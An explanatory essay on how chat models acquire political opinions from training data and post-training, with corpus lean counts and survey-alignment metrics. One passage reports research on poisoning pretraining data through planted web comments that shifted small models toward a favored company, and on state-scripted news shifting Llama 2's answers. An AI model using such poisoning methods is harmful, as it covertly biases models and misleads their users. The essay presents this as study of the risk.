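# Should chat models reflect, override or stay out of the opinions in their training data?

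## The question and the three possible answers

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that its developer trains in two phases. In the first and much larger phase, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next token, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text that includes books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. That text contains the views of millions of people on abortion, immigration, taxes and religion, and to predict it well, the network has to learn how people with those views write. The second phase turns the network into an assistant and also changes which views appear in its output. Developers must therefore choose whether to let the assistant repeat the opinions in its training data in some proportion, replace some of them, or keep the assistant from taking sides.

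### From predictor to assistant

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents and does not answer questions in the ordinary sense. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some stray calendar facts, the sort of text that follows such a phrase on the web. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, replied that Bush was president and gave the dates of his two terms.

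A base model has to predict whoever might be writing, so it can write as nearly anyone. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author with a large cast of characters. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, it has to model Obama, and to continue a forum argument, it has to model each participant. A base model therefore has something like a stance for each kind of document that discusses immigration, rather than a single stance on the subject. When it is asked about immigration with no context to show who is speaking, its answer is some blend of these stances.

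Post-training is everything developers then do to the base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject, gives the usual order. First comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Next is preference optimization, in which people or other models compare answers and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. (Two methods are PPO, which usually uses a separate model to predict raters' preferences, and DPO, which learns directly from the pairs of answers.) Last is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Lambert describes the preference stage as mostly about style. But an example answer about gun control has content as well as style, and so does a rater's choice between two such answers. Marks and colleagues favor the account that post-training narrows the model's large cast of characters to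 one, the Assistant, and refines its traits and beliefs, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

Suppose a user types "Should abortion be legal?" The model computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. This process can produce a yes, a no, a list of arguments, a change of subject or a polite refusal, and post-training has made some of these more likely than others. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, conclude that any response, including a refusal, encodes an opinion, because a subjective question has no correct answer for developers to aim at. That is a little too strong, since a refusal to discuss abortion does not support either side. But it does imply that an assistant should keep quiet about abortion, and a user who got the same refusal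 to a question about slavery would fairly take it as a position.

### Opinions in the text, in the public and in the model

People who call a model biased may mean that it departs from its training text, from public opinion, or from the truth. Each of these complaints needs different evidence.

The corpus opinion distribution is the balance of opinions in the training text. It reflects how much text expresses each opinion, not how many people hold it, so someone who posts every day counts for more than someone who never writes. A developer who filters out one website or repeats another also shifts the distribution, even if nobody has changed their mind.

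A population's opinion distribution is the share of its members who choose each option when pollsters ask. What people tell pollsters can differ from what they do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models as predictors of about 10,000 real decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Post-trained models did better on one-shot textbook games and simple lotteries, where people stay closer to what theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues interpret this as post-training pulling predictions toward conduct that people endorse and away from how they behave. The study used games rather than opinion polls, but anyone who wants a model to mirror "what people think" also has to decide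 whether that means what people endorse or what their behavior shows.

A model's own opinion distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to a question's answer options, or how often it picks each option when researchers ask the question many times. Santurkar and colleagues use "opinion" as shorthand for the views a model passes on from the people who shaped it, without claiming that the model has views itself. The policy question doesn't require that claim either. A model's representativeness is how close its distribution is to that of a stated population when the prompt contains no special instructions. Spread is a separate property. A public split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" has the same average as one in which everybody picks the middle option, but a much wider spread. Steering means prompting or training a model to answer as a stated group or country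 would.

### Reflect, override, abstain

One survey question put to a long-obsolete chat model is enough to show how the main policies differ. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave a chat model made by Anthropic questions from international surveys and compared its answers with those of people in many countries. One question asked which is more important, a good democracy or a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

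An assistant that reflects opinions gives them in the proportions found in a chosen population. If it reflected Americans, it would say "a strong economy" in about 41 conversations out of 100, and if it reflected Russians, in about 83. Always giving the most common answer would not be reflection, because minority opinions would disappear from the output. The developer has to choose a population before the policy yields a figure. Averaging the three countries equally gives about 58%. Weighting them by population gives less, because the United States has more than twice as many people as Russia, and neither rule is obviously neutral. The developer might instead choose the product's users, or the adults of whichever country the user is in. It also has to choose a date, because a public may well rank democracy and prosperity differently in a slump than in a boom. *On the Alignment of Large Language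 Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares models with public opinion over time as well as by country and language.

To override is to deliberately give a different answer from the inherited or majority one, for a stated reason. A developer might believe that no amount of economic growth can make up for losing the rights that democratic government protects, and train the assistant to answer "a good democracy" to both Americans and Russians. Another developer might think poverty is the greater evil and train the opposite answer. Both would be overriding American opinion. They should tell users their reason so that users can argue with it.

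A model abstains when it gives no opinion of its own, whether by refusing, hedging or only informing. Here the assistant might reply that it takes no side, or explain only what economists have found about growth under elected governments. Multiple-choice tests handle abstention badly because they can count a hedge as an opinion. When Durmus and colleagues asked the same model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it placed 67.3% on "Depends on the situation", and its written reply added that, as an AI system, it does not make moral judgments. A related but fuller response, the range-of-views answer, lays out all the reasonable positions on a question. Researchers also call this Overton pluralism.

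The gap between 1.35% and 41.2% is a fault only if an assistant ought to answer as Americans do. Santurkar and colleagues, who built a measure of such gaps, decline to treat this as a general rule, because matching a group can mean matching its racism and no single model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

### Intended and accidental override

The 1.35% figure looks like an override, because the model almost never gave an answer that two in five Americans and most Russians give. But the figure doesn't show that anybody decided on this result, and the training history is consistent with several explanations.

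According to Durmus and colleagues, most of the pre-training text was in English, and most of the human raters were North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. That seems unlikely to fully explain the result, because raters who shared their country's views would have been split on this question, and a split alone would not produce 1.35%. The developer also used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a short list of written principles. Some principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and training on them could plausibly also create a preference for democracy. Others encouraged perspectives from outside the United States, which, going by the Turkish and Russian figures, should have had the opposite effect. Models trained on human feedback also tend to spread their probability less evenly over the options than base models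 do, so a mild lean toward democracy may have become near-certainty without anyone addressing the subject in training. The researchers could not tell in advance how these factors would combine, and they left the analysis to later work.

An override is intended if the developer chose it, and accidental if training produced it without anyone choosing it. An accidental override is not strictly a policy, but the user sees the same answer either way.

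Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show how easily the accidental kind can arise. They collected survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, Democrats and Republicans for instance, gave different answers. From these they built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples, and they post-trained three base models on them. Their score counts the questions on which the model sides with each group:

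agreement with group 1 = (answers matching group 1) ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A model that copied a 70–30 mixture would score 0.7. On questions that the training set covered, every training recipe tested produced models more lopsided than the data. On questions that the set left out, the models still shifted toward the favored group, though less. Amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but they still leaned the same way as the data. The training sets consisted entirely of opinion questions, unlike ordinary post-training data, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial product. It does show how a developer who favors nobody can gather data that happens to lean 60–40 and end up with a model that leans further.

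Telling the two kinds apart takes evidence beyond the answer itself, such as a comparison of the model before and after each training stage, or a written policy that predates the training and predicts the answer. Developers now publish such policies. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for model behavior, the assistant should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, whatever a survey or a corpus might contain. The same short passage calls for abstention on euthanasia, where the assistant should generally present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Anthropic, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), asks its model to give balanced information on political questions and not to volunteer political opinions. It also concedes that its broader approach to ethics is "not fully neutral".

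Both documents came out well after the 2023 model, so neither can explain the 1.35%, but outsiders can check later models against them. Under either one, a model that avoided "a strong economy" 99 times in 100 would probably be breaking its developer's policy. This is not certain, because a forced choice leaves little room for the balanced reply that both companies want. Both companies also let business customers change these defaults within limits. Anthropic gives the example of a customer who wants one-sided material for debate practice. A slanted answer in a finished product may therefore result from a customer's decision rather than the developer's.

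### Settled fact, contested value and mixtures of the two

The sensible policy depends heavily on the kind of question. The shape of the Earth is a settled fact, regardless of how many people believe it is flat. If one person in ten in some country believed this, an assistant that reflected that country's opinions would tell one user in ten something false. On such questions, OpenAI asks the assistant to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support, and serious arguments for doing otherwise are hard to find.

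Whether euthanasia should be legal is a contested question of value, because people can agree on every medical and legal fact and still disagree about the answer. Whether slavery should be legal is also a question of value, but OpenAI exempts it from the no-stance rule because the company treats slavery as a violation of fundamental human rights. Somebody has to judge which value questions are settled, and surveys are not enough to decide this because a majority can be wrong about such questions.

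Most political questions involve both facts and values. Whether to raise taxes on the wealthy depends partly on how much revenue the tax would bring in and how much capital would leave, which economists can study, and partly on what is fair. The World Values Survey, one of the sources that Durmus and colleagues used, includes a question on whether employers should put their own country's people ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce. The answer depends on the empirical matter of how immigration affects employment, and also on a moral judgment about what a country owes to newcomers. Even a question that looks like pure opinion can involve a factual claim. The Pew Research Center has asked people in many countries whether men make better business executives than women, and agreement is partly a belief about performance that evidence could count against. A model whose answer differs from the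 public's on that question may be correcting an error.

The choice between democracy and the economy also mixes values with predictions. One person who picks "a strong economy" may value prosperity above democracy. Another may value democracy more but believe that it collapses without growth, a prediction that could be false. Both give the same survey answer. An assistant replying in prose can correct the prediction if the evidence is against it and still abstain on which value matters more. Anthropic leaves room for this by asking for multiple perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus", which makes evidence and moral agreement two separate tests.

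Separating the parts of a question does not remove the need to choose a population. OpenAI asks the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. For the part that evidence cannot settle, attention has to depend mostly on acceptance, and the view that a strong economy matters more is about twice as widely accepted in Russia as in the United States.

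## What political opinions the training text contains

The companies behind the best-known chat models disclose little about their training text, so outsiders cannot measure its opinions directly. Researchers instead study open models whose developers publish the training text. These models are smaller and weaker than the commercial ones, but they probably learn from similar web pages.

### How many documents lean left or right

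The most detailed count is in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025). They drew random samples from the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose models with no training data in common so that a shared dataset could not explain any pattern they found. Each pre-training sample had 200,000 or 500,000 documents, from which they excluded code, mathematics and non-English text. Of the three models, only Olmo 3 has every training stage open, so they also sampled its supervised fine-tuning examples and used all of its preference data.

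Two language models then labeled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider its vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), the policies it supports and what it leaves out. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the document got the political label. If they chose opposite political labels, one model's choice took priority. "Neutral" covers both computer help pages and even-handed articles on taxation.

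| Text | Where developers used it | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
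| Olmo 3 preference data | Preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, about 5.4% of pre-training documents and 2.5% of post-training documents leaned left or right politically. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets.

The direction of this result is more certain than the exact figures. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated, the classifier identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 documents from Olmo's own training text, it identified 81% and 89%. It missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents in both tests, so the true left-to-right ratios are probably somewhat higher than those in the table. The 5.4% figure for political content is less certain. The classifier labeled about one in seven neutral news articles as political, and the second test included no neutral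 documents. The error rate should be much lower on most web pages, which are less political than news articles. But because about 95% of documents are neutral, mislabeling just 1% of those would produce roughly a sixth of the apparent political content.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the lean by tracing documents to news outlets. Of the documents traced to a left- or right-leaning outlet, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list leaned left and they counted only documents that the classifier had already labeled left or right. But the list consists of the most-visited American news sites, so the predominance of left-leaning outlets among them is one plausible source of the lean.

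*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) covers 15 sensitive topics in C4, an older web corpus. It also finds a lean to the left, which is strong on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion but slight on economic topics. Ceron and colleagues found a stronger left lean on economics in the Pile, where they counted 1,680 documents against free-market policies and 611 in favor. The two studies used different topics and labeling methods, so it's hard to say which is closer to the truth.

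At least part of the ratio of 6.28 in the fine-tuning examples may come from safety training rather than a developer's political agenda. Common themes of the political documents in that dataset include harmful stereotypes, discrimination and respect for others, which are typical of examples that teach an assistant not to be abusive. A classifier could label such an answer left-leaning even if its writer was thinking only about safety. If these examples shifted the model's opinions, the developer would be overriding the opinions in the training data by accident. Measuring how far they move a model requires experiments on the separate training stages.

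### Whether the models take the same positions

Ceron and colleagues compared text with models using 239 policy statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters to parties) in seven European countries. One statement is a proposal for free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. Each statement relates to one or more of eight policy issues, such as the welfare state, migration, and law and order. The researchers wrote six versions of each statement, including a negated one, combined them with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers into a stance on each issue, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favor).

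For the text, they had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether each political document supported or opposed each policy, and then calculated:

stance of the text = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, a stance of 0.54. On restricting migration, 459 were in favor and 533 against, a stance of −0.07. The lean therefore varies widely by issue. The labels for these stances had an average precision (the share that were correct) of 78%, and 69% on law and order.

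Across issues, the models' stances correlated with those in their training text at 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The Olmo 3 base model correlated at 0.92 with its main pre-training text and 0.91 with the late pre-training text, so most of the resemblance existed before post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model correlated at 0.96 with the fine-tuning examples. Falcon 2 scored 0.88. Pythia scored 0.66, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it gave many invalid answers.

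These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight points, one per policy issue. The correlation between the Olmo base model and its main training text has a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.99. Five of the seven correlations in the average come from versions of Olmo 3, the only family with every training stage open, and all the text and questions were in English. The left-right scale is also crude, because the classifier's instructions defined it by American party positions. A document that favors both generous welfare and strict border control doesn't fit clearly anywhere on it.

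The correlations are also hard to read as cause and effect because the four pre-training corpora are so similar. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably match the Pile, which it never trained on, about as well as it matches its own text. Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are, so a model twice as extreme as its text on every issue would still score 1. Ceron and colleagues accept that their result is an association and that changing the data might not shift a model in proportion. Showing that the text causes a model's stances requires an experiment that changes the text.

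### Why the text is not a sample of the public

A pollster tries to give every adult the same chance of selection and counts each answer once. Text on the web doesn't represent people equally in this way. For example, volunteer editors write most of Wikipedia, which developers use to train language models (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 14% of its editors worldwide identify as women, according to a Wikimedia Foundation survey cited in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025).

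Wikipedia makes up only about 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but it also has an indirect influence through quality filters. To build such a filter, developers typically train a small classifier to tell examples of good text from ordinary web pages. They then score every page by its resemblance to the good examples and discard the low scorers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) points out that many filters used Wikipedia, books and newswire as their good examples, and that this choice is a value judgment about whose writing belongs in the corpus. The paper tested such a filter on high school newspapers and found that it favored schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) recounts.

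Newer filters select for different text. The widely used DCLM filter learned to identify good text from synthetic assistant answers and top-voted replies on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). It gives high scores to pages that resemble a chatbot's answer or a popular explainer. Some developers also repeat the highest-scoring pages, so the model trains on those writers' text several times. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model, found that this worked better than only removing the low-scoring pages.

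The left lean was probably already in the web text, and the filters mostly changed which sources' left-leaning text was kept. RefinedWeb's developers used no quality filter of this kind, yet its ratio of 2.27 is higher than the 1.77 of Dolma 3, whose developers did use one. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so comparing them is not a clean test of the filters' effect.

### State media and planted comments

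Publishers can also keep their pages out of the data by blocking the programs that collect them. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, studied one effect of this in FineWeb, a large open collection of web text. They looked at state media, which includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls. The controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last steep increase happened mainly because independent outlets blocked collection. Part of the overall rise depends on how the outlets are classified. With labels from 2022 instead of 2025, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

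State media hardly affect the overall balance in English, where they made up 0.19% of pages in 2025. They matter far more in languages with little text online, supplying 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. In both languages, about three-fifths of those state media pages come from controlled outlets.

Counting pages by web address misses most of the text copied from state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open training corpus, for long passages that matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only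 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Those documents make up about 0.2% of the corpus, the same share that Li and colleagues found for Chinese by counting addresses in a different collection. The rest came from other sites, so a filter that blocks state outlets would miss them.

Waight and colleagues also tested for a causal effect by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2, an older open model, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news that the state had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favorable to China's government, and the scripted news did so most. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. For example, the original answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, and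 the version trained on scripted news answered no. This is good evidence that training text can cause a model to take a political stance. The size of the effect may be different in other models, because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese beforehand and a few thousand articles could have a large influence.

The evidence for commercial models is less direct. Several could complete between 3% and almost 10% of the distinctive state phrases the researchers tested, so this material was probably in their training data. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also described governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

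A government can shape the text by removing opinions as well as by adding them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model built to cover languages more equally, notes that Russian law suppresses public disagreement with the state on subjects such as LGBT rights. Russian web text on those subjects therefore makes Russians appear to agree with the state more than they do. In response, the model's developers filtered state propaganda out of their Russian data before training, which was a deliberate override of opinions in the text.

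Private groups could plant opinions too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under a web article would end up in a training corpus. About 3.4% of the pages they scanned had comments, 71.9% of planted comments remained after text was extracted from the page, and 5.5% of those passed filtering. Together, these rates give 0.13% of all pages, twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. An attacker would have to post on every page that takes comments to reach that figure, and the researchers simulated the posting rather than looking for real campaigns. They then trained small models on text containing planted claims that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, making planted text 0.1% of the training data raised the preference for the favored company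 from 52.5% to 71.5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap over a clean model shrank from 19 points to less than 3. Planting opinions in a base model therefore looks feasible, but it's much less clear that they would survive in a finished assistant.

### Matching the text and matching a population

A chat model could "reflect" opinions by matching their distribution in its training corpus or by matching the opinions of a population, and the evidence suggests that a model can do one without the other. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compared the two using 32 questions on US Supreme Court cases, each of which pollsters had put to between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight chat models and searched five open corpora for documents on each case. The answers of two early Olmo assistants correlated with the opinions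 in their own training text at 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the surveyed public, or with Democrats or Republicans separately.

Meta's Llama 3 70B was one exception. Its correlation with a stand-in for its training text (0.53) was not significantly higher than its correlation with Democrats (0.48). The questions also forced a choice between two answers. Only the Olmo models had trained on exactly the text that the researchers searched, but the corpora resembled each other and differed from the survey respondents.

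One of the 32 questions was whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The survey found that 53.6% of Americans, 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought states could not. A developer who wants a model to match one of these groups can aim for that group's survey answers, but must move the model away from the training text wherever the text and the group disagree. Leaving the text's balance of opinion alone favors people whose words others copy and whose pages pass the filter, and that balance can change with the next crawl.

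## How a model's opinions are compared with survey results

To compare a model's opinions with a public's, researchers take a survey question with published results, work out how the model's answers divide among the options, calculate how far that division is from the public's, and average the result over many questions. The public's figures are fairly settled, because pollsters publish the share who chose each option and weight respondents to correct for groups that their sample underrepresents. Methods for measuring the model's answers are much less settled, and small decisions about them can change which public the model appears to resemble.

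### Getting a distribution from a model

The most common method uses the probabilities of the option letters. Santurkar and colleagues give the model the question with its options labeled A, B, C and so on, end the prompt with "Answer:", and record the probability of each letter as the next token. They ignore every other token and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model gives A 20%, B 30% and the remaining 50% to words such as "Sure" or "As", it counts as 40% A and 60% B. If the survey offered a "Refused" option, they compare the model's refusals with people's separately. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) tests a variant that prevents the model from producing anything except an option.

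The answer letter with the highest first-token probability may be quite different from the answer the model would write out. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for six chat models on 414 opinion questions. They disagreed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. Refusals were a major reason, since the smallest model declined about half the questions in writing. Another was formatting, since the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time when the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C". These models are old and the mismatch shrank with size, so it is probably smaller in current models. But checking this requires reading the written answers, and *Look at the Text* (2024) cautions against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

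A second method lets the model answer in its own words many times and has a judge, usually another language model, assign each reply to a survey option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this without showing the model the options, which removes any effect of the options' letters and order. The judge also introduces errors. Its agreement with a human expert was 0.66 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

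The third method is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. This tests what the model can report about a population's opinions, which is different from how it answers the questions itself. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed the difference by telling models a biased coin's chance of heads and asking them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" were often far from the stated chance, but the percentages they wrote out and their sequences of 30 simulated flips came close.

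### Turning the gap into a score

Santurkar and colleagues score each question with the 1-Wasserstein distance (WD), which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. They number the options from 1 to N. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.10, and moving them by two options costs 0.20. The highest possible cost is N − 1, when the whole public is at one end and the model is at the other. Dividing by this gives a score from 0 to 1:

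alignment score = 1 − WD ÷ (N − 1)

Meister and colleagues use total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to a different option, however near or far:

total variation distance = ½ × sum over all options of |public's share − model's share|

Durmus and colleagues use 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. If p, q and m are the shares of the public, the model and that average on each option, then:

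Jensen–Shannon distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

The last two measures ignore the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1, the worst possible, but their alignment scores are 0.67 and 0. The Wasserstein distance is more sensible here, but it assumes that neighboring options are equally far apart and has no clear meaning for unordered options, such as a list of countries.

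On all three measures, a model that answers at random can come out closer to the public than one that always picks the most popular answer. Suppose that 10% of the public choose the first of four ordered options, 40% the second, 30% the third and 20% the fourth. If a model always picks the second option, 10% of its answers must move one place down the scale to match the public, 30% one place up and 20% two places up, so WD = 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.80. The score is 1 − 0.80 ÷ 3 = 0.73. If a model answers at random, with 25% on each option, only 15% of its answers must move from the first option to the second and 5% from the fourth to the third, so WD = 0.20 and the score is 0.93.

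| Model | WD | Alignment score | Total variation distance | 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most popular answer | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Random, 25% each | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The random model scores as more representative on every measure, although its answers have nothing to do with the question. The formulas reward spread by design, and a model that always gives the most popular answer leaves out 60% of this public. But a high score doesn't show that a model has learned how opinion divides.

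The random model's score also depends heavily on which public it is compared with. In a second public that splits 5/80/10/5, the random model scores 0.75 and the majority answer scores 0.92. Someone who saw only the random model's two scores, 0.93 and 0.75, might conclude that its training data overrepresented the first public.

The same model can match survey results well or badly depending on how researchers obtain its answers. Meister and colleagues asked models to answer real surveys as particular groups would, and included a baseline that gave every option an equal share. The baseline's average total variation distance from the survey results was 0.363, where lower is better. GPT-4 did much worse than the baseline (0.550) when they used the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, and much better (0.229) when they asked it for percentages.

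### Option order and near-random answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that real models can resemble the random model. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, to 43 models and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. The questions concern facts about the respondent, such as sex, health insurance and whether the person gave birth in the past year. Americans divide almost evenly on the question about sex and very unevenly on the one about giving birth, but the spread of any given model's answers was surprisingly similar on both.

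The order and labels of the options explained much of what the models did. To measure this, the researchers repeated each question with the answers in different orders and calculated:

A-bias = share of choices that fall on the letter A − 1 ÷ number of options

A model that responds only to the content of the answers would score 0, because each answer is labeled A equally often. Every model showed substantial A-bias, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. People also favor options that come early in a list, but the models favored the letter A even when it wasn't first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), which tested changes to survey questions such as reversing the options, similarly found that models' response biases are generally unlike people's.

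The standard correction averages a model's answers over all orders of the options. If a model always picks A, every answer is labeled A equally often, so its corrected distribution is exactly even. Base models of every size came close to this, with corrected answers split almost evenly among the options on every question. Chat models' corrected answers varied more from question to question but were usually no closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the most human-like of the 43 models, was closer to the census than to random answering on only 6 of the 25 questions.

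Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the opinion surveys that Santurkar and Durmus had used, which have about 1,500 and 2,300 questions respectively. Models again appeared closest to the groups with the most evenly divided answers. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic, and that models matched widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In those surveys, the best-matched groups had the most evenly divided answers of any income, ideological or religious group, and widowed people and those over 65 had the least evenly divided answers in their categories. Before the correction for order, three of the most heavily trained chat models did not follow this pattern, so it may be weaker in large modern models.

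This seriously weakens the claim that base models represent the public well, at least where the evidence is a high alignment score from letter probabilities. In Santurkar and colleagues' results, the early base model ada scored higher than the eight other models with every ideological group, from very conservative (0.81) to very liberal (0.79). It seems unlikely that ada represented both groups best, and near-random answers would produce the same result. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their findings held when they reordered the options, but this check guards only against a preference for option A and doesn't rule out near-random answers.

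Base models do contain some information about public opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues questioned three of them through simulated interviews, without lettered answer options, and compared the results with the answers of the general public and six groups. The base models' Wasserstein distance was lower than that of an even split across the options in 20 of 21 comparisons. Their total variation distance was lower in only 11, so they often landed near the right option without matching its exact share. Converted to alignment scores, the best base model averaged about 0.86 and the even split 0.81, so a score of 0.8 on these questions would not show that a model had learned anything about public opinion.

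### Forced choice and free answers

A chat model that abstains creates a different problem, because it gives no answer to compare with the survey results. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studies this with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. In 10 of 12 earlier studies that gave the quiz to language models, researchers told the model to pick one of the options.

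Without that instruction, none of the ten models they tested answered every question, and four gave no usable answers. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were refusals. The studies that forced a choice had therefore turned abstention, or something close to the range-of-views answer, into a political position. Adding to the instruction that the user would otherwise lose their job made one version of GPT-3.5 comply more often and the Llama 2 models comply less.

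Trivial rewording also changed the results. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such paraphrases, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 propositions, and its overall position on the quiz shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions.

Röttger and colleagues then asked two of the models to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. On about a third of the propositions, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version mostly disagreed in its writing, and no proposition shifted from disagreement to agreement. This suggests that part of the difference comes from a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements, or of arguing against propositions in essays, rather than from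 a change of political view. The researchers recommend limiting claims to a particular use, such as how a model writes about gun control, rather than making claims about a model's politics in general.

Two reasonable questionnaires can give different results for the same models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting advice questionnaire and questions from real Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire and with centrist parties on the referendums. One possible reason is that the referendum questions make the costs of a policy more concrete. Two of the models voted no on the referendums regardless of which political side that favored.

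### Stances in realistic writing tasks

Röttger's later work replaces the questionnaire with writing requests. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combines 3,916 request templates from logs of real chats, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. The researchers ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models, and a judge model rated each text on a five-point scale from only favorable to only unfavorable, with refusals counted separately. The judge often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never rated a favorable text as unfavorable.

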